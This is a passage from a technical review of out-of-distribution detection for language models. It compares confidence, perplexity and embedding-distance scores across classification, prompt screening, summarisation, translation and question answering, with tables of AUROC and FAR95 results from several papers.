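| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned features | 72.6 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained features | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained features | 92.7 | 78.7 |

The fine-tuned features beat MSP on both kinds of shift, and the pretrained features beat perplexity on both. Changing the formula applied to the classifier's output helped far less. The energy score and two other variants of MSP improved the average FAR95 by about 1.3 to 1.4 points.

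The results on individual dataset pairs mostly match the averages. Measured by FAR95 with ID recall fixed, Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features beats perplexity on all eight pairs. On fine-tuned features, it beats MSP on seven pairs and loses on SST-2 against IMDB by less than a point.

The largest gain over MSP is on ROSTD, where MSP accepts 51.2% of the unknown requests and Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features accepts 1.1%. Both scores use the same fine-tuned RoBERTa. The classifier probably places many unknown requests far from every known class but on the confident side of a decision boundary, where only a distance score can detect them.

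The best results for background shift need more caution. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features accepts only 0.01% of the OOD reviews. But the two datasets differ greatly in length, and a pretrained embedding encodes length, so the detector may partly be measuring text length. On the toxicity datasets, it accepts 44.4% of OOD texts when tweets are ID and 73.7% when Wikipedia comments are ID. That is better than MSP and perplexity, which both accept about 90% or more, but still far from solving the problem.

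### Does a detector need fine-tuning?

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found an equally strong contrast. They tested RoBERTa-base on eight pairs in which the ID and OOD texts came from different datasets. Seven pairs had 20 Newsgroups as ID, and the other had IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD. Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features had an AUROC of at least 99.0% on every pair. For IMDB against SST-2, it was 99.6%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

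When they split the News Category stories into known and unseen classes, the order reversed:

| Features | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 55.0 | 81.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.7 | 92.5 |

Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features is close to chance at 55.0%. The nearest-neighbour score gets 81.6% from the same features, so the choice of distance also matters here.

The angles between embeddings help explain the contrast. In the pretrained network, the average 20 Newsgroups post was about 4° from the mean of its class, while the means of different classes were only 1.5° apart. The posts therefore formed one cluster, which was easy to separate from film reviews but gave little information about classes. After one pass of fine-tuning, the class means were about 91° apart, and a typical post was about 20° from the mean of its own class. Uppaal and colleagues conclude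 that OOD texts from another domain fall between these class clusters, close enough to at least one to cause errors.

Longer fine-tuning made detection across datasets worse. In one version of the experiment, with 20 Newsgroups as ID and RTE as OOD, the AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass over the data to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early, which keeps more of the pretrained structure but lowers classification accuracy somewhat.

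Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new output layer does not avoid this compromise. The best frozen version classified 61% of 20 Newsgroups posts correctly after 100 passes through the training data, while training the whole network reached 86% in ten. A system that has to classify well and also detect new domains is therefore better off keeping the original network alongside the fine-tuned one.

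#### A label that looks like MSP

The 2025 tests of likelihood ratios by Zhang and colleagues include results from Uppaal and colleagues. The figures in one row match Uppaal and colleagues' Mahalanobis results for a RoBERTa fine-tuned with cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. The row is labelled "CE (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016)", so readers could easily mistake it for MSP. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and SST-2 as OOD, for instance, both papers give an AUROC of 98.1% and a false positive rate of 8.7%.

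That table therefore doesn't show how the likelihood ratio compares with MSP. It does compare the ratio with distances on pretrained features, but both reach about 100%, so the test is too easy to show which is better. The distance score does, however, use a network many times smaller than Llama-7B.

Uppaal and colleagues did test MSP separately. Distance scores consistently beat it, whichever of three training objectives they used for fine-tuning.

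### What does fine-tuning erase?

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes general information about language that the classifier doesn't need. To test this, they used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular property from an embedding. One probe was trained to estimate sentence length and another to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, neither of which determines whether a film review is positive.

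They applied the probes to copies of RoBERTa saved at different points during fine-tuning on SST-2. As fine-tuning went on, the model classified reviews more accurately, but both probes became less accurate. The AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews with Mahalanobis distance also fell.

These trends could share a cause without the lost features being responsible for the worse detection. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three ways of fine-tuning that preserve more of the pretrained network. If the explanation is right, each should improve the detection of background shift:

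| Method of fine-tuning | FAR95, background shift | FAR95, semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| RecAdam, an optimizer designed to limit forgetting | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Learning rate ten times higher for the output layer | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Output layer first, then the whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| Pretrained features, for comparison | 29.9 | 70.7 |

All three methods help, which supports the explanation, but none works nearly as well as the pretrained features. Of the three, training the output layer first gives the largest improvement on background shift, but it is also the only one that makes semantic shift harder to detect.

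The probes are less informative about which features matter. Sentence length is the most obvious difference between SST-2 and IMDB, so losing length information would hurt detection on this pair even if the model kept the rest of the background information. Chen and colleagues report similar trends on their other background shifts. A stronger test would match ID and OOD texts by length and check whether fine-tuning still makes detection worse.

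### Combining the distances

Since a developer seldom knows which shift will occur, Chen and colleagues combine both sets of features in a score called GNOME. It averages the Mahalanobis distance from the pretrained network, *d*_pre, and the one from the fine-tuned network, *d*_ft, after putting them on a common scale:

GNOME(*x*) = ½ [(*d*_pre − *m*_pre) / *s*_pre + (*d*_ft − *m*_ft) / *s*_ft]

Each *m* is the average distance for held-out ID texts, and each *s* is the standard deviation. (The paper puts a minus sign in front, so that low values mean OOD.) Without this rescaling, the distance with larger values would dominate the average. Leaving out the rescaling raised the FAR95 for background shift from 36.9% to 44.0%, although it lowered the FAR95 for semantic shift by about three points.

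The average FAR95s for the eight dataset pairs, in percent, were:

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65.8 | 93.4 | 79.6 |
| MSP | 88.9 | 56.9 | 72.9 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained features | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 |
| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 |

GNOME has by far the best average, although on each kind of shift one of its two components does better than GNOME itself. It also does well on inputs from other tasks, with an average FAR95 of 13.0%, compared with 60.0% for MSP and 17.9% for pretrained features alone.

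Averaging the two distances can weaken detection when an OOD text changes only one of them. Suppose the text raises the pretrained distance by three standard deviations and leaves the fine-tuned distance unchanged. If both distances follow bell curves of the same width and vary independently, the pretrained distance alone has an AUROC of about 98%. The average has about 93%, because the fine-tuned distance adds only noise. A developer who expected mainly new domains would give the pretrained distance more weight, but tuning the weights on data requires OOD examples.

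GNOME needs two passes through a network, one for each version of RoBERTa, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Chen and colleagues combined MSP from five separately trained classifiers, the average FAR95 was still 68.6%. Evidently the five classifiers mostly make the same mistakes, while the two versions of RoBERTa provide different information.

With an average FAR95 of 36.5%, the detector still misses more than a third of the OOD texts when it flags 5% of the ID texts. It misses about 64% of news stories from unseen classes and 86% of the tweets when Wikipedia comments are ID. The results also depend on the pretrained network. GNOME's average was 44.9% with RoBERTa-large and 51.0% with BERT, so switching to a bigger or older network of the same kind requires new tests.

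Results also depend on how a single embedding is extracted from the pretrained network. RoBERTa produces a vector for every token, and the main tests use only the vector of a special token at the start of the text. Averaging over all tokens in the first and last layers lowered the FAR95 of pretrained features from 70.7% to 47.5% under semantic shift, but raised it from 29.9% to 36.0% under background shift. GNOME's overall result barely changed, at 35.9%, presumably because the fine-tuned features already supplied most of what averaging added.

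#### Could one combine MSP and perplexity?

GNOME combines two distances, so its success doesn't show how well MSP and perplexity would work together. But a developer could use the same method, rescaling log-perplexity and negative MSP using held-out ID texts and then averaging them. MSP would probably need a transformation first, because most of its values are just below 1. The gap between the two highest logits is more evenly spread, so it would be easier to rescale.

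The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate, using the average AUROCs that Chen and colleagues report and assuming that the two scores vary independently. The combination would reach an AUROC of about 77% on both background shift and semantic shift, close to the better single score in each case. It would therefore protect against choosing the wrong score, but wouldn't be much better than the right one.

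Even if this estimate is a few points too low, the combination would still score well below pretrained features on background shift (93.3%) and fine-tuned features on semantic shift (88.5%). The combination would make the most sense when a system already runs a classifier and a language model but gives the developer access only to their probabilities.

An alternative is to keep separate thresholds and flag a text when either score crosses its own. If each threshold flags 2.5% of ID texts, together they flag at most 5%. When the scores are averaged, a normal value from one detector can cancel out a strong sign of OOD text from the other, and using separate thresholds reduces this problem. It also records which score triggered the flag, which may help a reviewer tell an unfamiliar domain from an unfamiliar request.

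### Newer embeddings and prompt screening

In 2026, Ganguly and colleagues applied feature distances to language model safety. Their detector, T3, learns what acceptable prompts look like and flags prompts that differ from them, so it needs no harmful examples in training. Its ID data is about 40,000 ordinary instructions and questions.

T3 calculates four statistics about a prompt's neighbourhood in each of three pretrained embedding models. One records whether the prompt falls inside the region around at least one safe prompt, which extends to that safe prompt's *k*-th nearest neighbour. Another counts how many such regions contain the prompt. A simple density model then learns which combinations of the 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts. T3 therefore still estimates density, but over 12 statistics instead of over all possible texts.

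On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, one version of T3 had an AUROC of 99.4% and flagged 2.0% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the harmful texts. The specialised safety classifier with the highest AUROC in the comparison flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. The same version of T3 was much weaker on some collections of harmful requests, with AUROCs of 60.8% on BeaverTails and 58.0% on XSTest.

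The tests mix a background shift with the shift that matters for safety. The safe texts are instructions to an assistant, but many of the toxic ones are social-media posts, so T3 could get a high AUROC partly by recognising tweets. Harmful requests are closer in form to the safe instructions, which may be why some are harder to detect. A fairer test would add harmless tweets to the ID data and then compare offensive tweets with harmless ones.

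Some results suggest that T3 detects more than a change of format. Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of 98% on a set of attacks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 reached 93.4% on a benchmark of harmless prompts that safety filters often reject by mistake. However, a fixed style of disguise could itself be easy to recognise, so the 98% result may not extend to other attacks.

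T3 fails when safe and harmful texts overlap in the embedding space. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people chose the better of two assistant responses. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as ID and the rejected ones as OOD. The responses in a pair can differ by a single word, and some chosen responses contain long lists of profanities. The embeddings of chosen and rejected responses were nearly identical, and every method the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 50%.

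## Do the scores work when the model generates its answer?

MSP has no obvious meaning for a summariser or a translator, because neither has a fixed list of classes. But both generate each token of their answer using a softmax over their vocabulary, so a developer can treat each token as a classification and average the model's confidence over the whole answer. This gives output perplexity, which detects OOD articles and sentences poorly. MSP works much better when a large language model has been trained to write a class label as its answer.

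### Output perplexity is a relative of MSP

For an input *x* and a generated answer of *T* tokens, output perplexity is

PPL(*y* | *x*) = exp[ −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ]

Output perplexity has almost the same formula as input perplexity, but the model writes the tokens instead of the user. A user's unfamiliar wording can get low probabilities, whereas the model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability. If it always picks the most probable token, every probability in the formula is the MSP of that step, so the output perplexity of a one-token answer is 1 divided by MSP.

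Output perplexity therefore shares MSP's main weakness, because a model can be confident about what to write next even when the input is nothing like its training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, call output perplexity the natural counterpart of negative MSP and conclude that perplexity is "ill-suited for OOD detection". Their conclusion is compatible with the 2021 results, in which perplexity detected new domains well, because Arora and colleagues measured the perplexity of the input rather than the output.

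### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pretrained summarisation model, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They then gave it articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit, and online conversations. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| OOD texts | Output perplexity | Average MSP per token | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 42.4 | 34.3 | 95.8 |
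| Newsroom (news) | 66.5 | 61.6 | 96.2 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 87.7 | 99.8 |
| ForumSum (forum conversations) | 80.0 | 71.5 | 99.3 |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 85.1 | 82.6 | 99.8 |

Output perplexity detects the Reddit stories fairly well, but on CNN/DailyMail it is worse than guessing. Averaging the perplexity of ten answers, each generated with different parts of the network randomly switched off, raised the CNN/DailyMail score only to 49.7% and took ten times as much computation.

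The relative Mahalanobis score uses the average embedding of the summary's tokens. It is the distance from the reference summaries in the training data minus the distance from summaries that the model wrote for general web pages. Perplexity doesn't use the web pages, but they explain little of the gap between the two scores, because ordinary Mahalanobis distance doesn't use them either and still had an AUROC of 94.4% on CNN/DailyMail.

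*AP-OOD* repeats most of this test and gets a similar AUROC for output perplexity on CNN/DailyMail (41.7%), but only 52.9% on Newsroom. When *AP-OOD* sets the threshold to accept 95% of the BBC articles, perplexity flags 22% of the CNN/DailyMail articles, more than four times the BBC rate, even though its AUROC on this dataset is below 50%. A minority of the CNN/DailyMail summaries must have very high perplexities, while most of the others have lower ones than a typical BBC summary.

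The paper also tests entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. Entropy had an average AUROC of 79.3% over four OOD sets, compared with 63.8% for output perplexity. The paper's own detector learns how much weight to give each token's embedding, because a plain average can hide the unusual ones. Using input embeddings, it reached 98.9%.

Output perplexity did even worse for translation. Ren and colleagues trained an English–French translator on WMT15, a standard translation dataset, and output perplexity had an AUROC between 34.3% and 65.7% on nine test sets. The table shows six of them, along with translation quality measured by BLEURT, an automatic metric on which higher is better. The translator scored 0.674 on held-out ID sentences.

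| OOD sentences | Translation quality | AUROC, output perplexity | AUROC, relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.781 | 39.2 | 35.5 |
| Medical | 0.643 | 36.3 | 84.5 |
| IT | 0.588 | 34.3 | 95.1 |
| Reddit comments | 0.565 | 63.3 | 92.2 |
| Subtitles | 0.552 | 35.9 | 95.9 |
| Koran | 0.491 | 65.7 | 93.9 |

The legal sentences aren't a serious failure for either score, because they share even more of their vocabulary with the training data than the held-out ID sentences do, and the model translates them better. The results for IT and subtitles are more worrying, because the model translates these sentences clearly worse than ID text but is usually more confident about them. They may be short and formulaic, which would make the next French word easy to predict.

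### Which answers are worth showing?

An OOD article can still get a good summary. Ren and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each of 100 summaries per dataset. The average rating, out of 1, was 0.70 for the BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for the SAMSum chats. Refusing every OOD article would discard CNN/DailyMail summaries that the workers rated almost as highly as the BBC ones.

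Ren and colleagues therefore propose selective generation, the counterpart of selective classification, in which the system shows only the answers with the best predicted quality. To test the predictions, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a score puts the summaries in the same order as the human raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated:

| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four |
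|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

If we ignore ties, a τ of 0.256 means that perplexity orders about 63% of pairs of summaries correctly, and 0.068 means about 53%. With 100 summaries per dataset, a τ of up to about 0.13 could easily arise by chance. Perplexity may therefore be useless for predicting quality on Reddit and SAMSum.

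The combined score adds the percentile ranks of perplexity and the distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other because perplexity reflects ambiguity in the data and the distance reflects a lack of training data. This is close to the older distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

How much the combination helps depends on the mix of inputs. On the BBC articles alone, it does no better than perplexity, so a service that receives almost only BBC articles would gain little from it. Much of its advantage on the four datasets together must come from telling the datasets apart, since their average quality differs so much.

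Ren and colleagues also removed the summaries with the worst predicted quality, a few at a time, and measured the average quality of the rest. The combined score gave the best average at almost every stage. With this score, they removed mostly Reddit and SAMSum summaries at first, and kept nearly all of the BBC and CNN/DailyMail ones until they had removed more than 30% of all summaries. For some CNN/DailyMail articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". Two of the three CNN/DailyMail summaries with the worst combined scores consisted of this sentence.

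For translation, perplexity's correlation with quality fell less on OOD text. Its τ with BLEURT was 0.309 on ID sentences and about 0.22 on the medical, IT, subtitle and Koran sentences. So perplexity helps predict which IT sentences the model will translate well, even though it can't identify them as OOD. Adding the input's relative Mahalanobis score raised τ over all the test sets from 0.286 to 0.361.

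### When a language model writes the label

A developer can fine-tune a large language model to write the name of the class instead of adding a classification layer. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) did this with LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* A class name may consist of several tokens, so they used only the probability of its first token, which might be "posi" for "positive". If two names started with the same token, they renamed one of the classes. MSP is the highest of these first-token probabilities.

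This MSP can behave differently from the usual one. If the softmax covers the whole vocabulary, as the paper's description suggests, the class probabilities don't have to add up to 1. A model might give "positive" a probability of 0.03 and "negative" 0.02, with the rest going to words that aren't labels. The MSP is then 0.03, whereas the MSP of an ordinary two-class classifier can't be below 0.5.

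Liu and colleagues first tested frozen models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the smallest. In one set of tests, the OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks. In the other, they trained on half of the banking or travel intents in CLINC150 and used the other half as OOD. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| ID data | MSP, frozen 7B | MSP, frozen 65B | MSP, fine-tuned 7B | Cosine distance, fine-tuned 7B |
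|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (other tasks as OOD) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups (other tasks as OOD) | 44.1 | 61.6 | 95.9 | 99.3 |
| Banking (unseen intents as OOD) | 72.0 | 82.3 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| Travel (unseen intents as OOD) | 58.4 | 73.9 | 94.2 | 97.8 |

A frozen model often fails to answer with a class name, which makes its MSP unreliable. Fine-tuning largely solves this problem. Fine-tuning also seems to matter more than size, since the fine-tuned 7B model beats the frozen 65B model on all four datasets. These results don't show whether MSP would improve in a larger fine-tuned model.

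The fine-tuned LLaMA still does much better than RoBERTa-large, whose MSP had an AUROC of 67.0% on the banking intents. Part of the difference may come from the training method, because every detector did worse when Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA's vocabulary layer with an ordinary classification layer.

Cosine distance, which uses the angles between embeddings, beats MSP on all four datasets. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID requests, MSP also accepts 26.9% of the unseen banking requests and 12.1% of the travel requests, compared with 14.7% and 4.9% for cosine distance. A distance score therefore remains the better choice when the developer has access to the embeddings.

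Liu and colleagues didn't test input perplexity. They fine-tuned LLaMA to predict only the label tokens, so it never learned to predict ID inputs. To get a useful perplexity score, a developer would also have to fine-tune on the input text, as the 2021 experiments did with GPT-2.

### Questions outside a model's speciality

A model fine-tuned to answer questions in one field may receive questions from another. Zhang and colleagues tested this with versions of Llama 2 specialised in mathematics, law and medicine. When they asked the mathematics model, MetaMath, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave 30 as its final answer.

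They expected a short question to contain too little evidence for a likelihood ratio, and an odd answer to contain more. So they compared the pretrained and fine-tuned models' probabilities for the question alone, for the answer alone, and for the answer given the question. The OOD questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). For the versions with 7 billion parameters, the AUROCs were, in percent:

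| ID questions | OOD questions | Question | Answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | SQuAD 2.0 | 11.2 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| GSM8K | BoolQ | 5.4 | 50.5 | 71.6 |
| GSM8K | PIQA | 97.6 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| MATH (mathematics) | SQuAD 2.0 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 73.9 |
| MATH | BoolQ | 13.0 | 61.4 | 75.1 |
| MATH | PIQA | 96.8 | 92.1 | 98.8 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | SQuAD 2.0 | 24.6 | 90.8 | 39.2 |
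| CaseHOLD | BoolQ | 38.7 | 88.8 | 13.1 |
| CaseHOLD | PIQA | 92.4 | 99.2 | 0.5 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | SQuAD 2.0 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQ | 92.7 | 80.1 | 35.2 |
| PubMedQA | PIQA | 100.0 | 86.1 | 24.7 |

The question ratio is below chance in half of the tests, usually far below. Short questions might explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one of 5.4%. Fine-tuning may have taught these models mainly to write answers. If so, they may not have become better at predicting questions in their own field, and the ratio depends on that improvement.

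The ratio on the answer alone is safer, with an average AUROC of 78.6% against 57.0% for the ratio on the question. On PubMedQA, however, the question ratio leads by 11 to 14 points. The answer ratio is also close to chance with GSM8K as ID and SQuAD or BoolQ as OOD, and it fell to 49.6% in one test of a 13-billion-parameter MetaMath model.

Zhang and colleagues write that the answer ratio consistently outperforms the others. Their own results for mathematics don't support this, since the ratio for the answer given the question is higher in all six tests. That ratio fails badly in law, however, and its formula suggests why it is fragile. The fine-tuned model generates the answer, so it tends to find the answer more probable than the pretrained model does, whatever the question. Averaged over the answers it might generate, the logarithm of the ratio is

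−KL(*p*_fine-tuned(· | *q*) ‖ *p*_pretrained(· | *q*))

This can never be positive. The detector works only if fine-tuning has changed the answers to OOD questions less than those to ID questions, which isn't guaranteed. The divergence also tends to grow with the length of the answer. If the law model gives short answers to legal questions and long ones to everyday questions, the everyday questions will look more in-distribution.

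### Token probabilities in recent work

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses the entropy of the model's final distribution over its vocabulary to detect OOD questions. With the science questions of OpenBookQA as ID, the standard model's AUROC was 78.3% on law questions and 76.2% on medical ones. Its AUROC was lower, at 61.1% and 68.7%, on the two sets of school science questions in ARC, which are much closer to the ID data. Changes that made the model estimate its uncertainty raised the law and medicine results to about 85% at best, but barely helped on the easier ARC set.

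Outsiders seldom have access to the training data that would define ID for a general-purpose chat model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the perplexity of the input as a substitute for that data. For OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, the paper finds that a statement's perplexity correlates strongly with how often its word sequences occur in the corpus. Input perplexity is therefore still useful in newer models as a rough measure of how familiar a text is.

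Much recent work on output probabilities tries to detect wrong answers instead of OOD inputs. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, tested a small Llama 3.2 model that reasons step by step about common-sense questions. Output perplexity detected its wrong answers with an AUROC of 63.2%. They also adapted an OOD score that measures how far the last-layer features are from the point where the model would choose a different token. This score, averaged over the answer, had an AUROC of 69.2%.

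One high-entropy token barely changes the average entropy of a long answer, just as a small edit barely changes input perplexity, yet that token could make the answer wrong. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the average token entropy with the maximum. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, they report better hallucination detection than any other method that needs only one answer and no access to the model's internals.

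That approach still needs the token probabilities to vary. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) finds almost no variation in small models, which tend to reply to hard questions with a single word or letter. They give every token a probability above 0.999 whether the answer is right or wrong, so no practical entropy threshold can separate the two.
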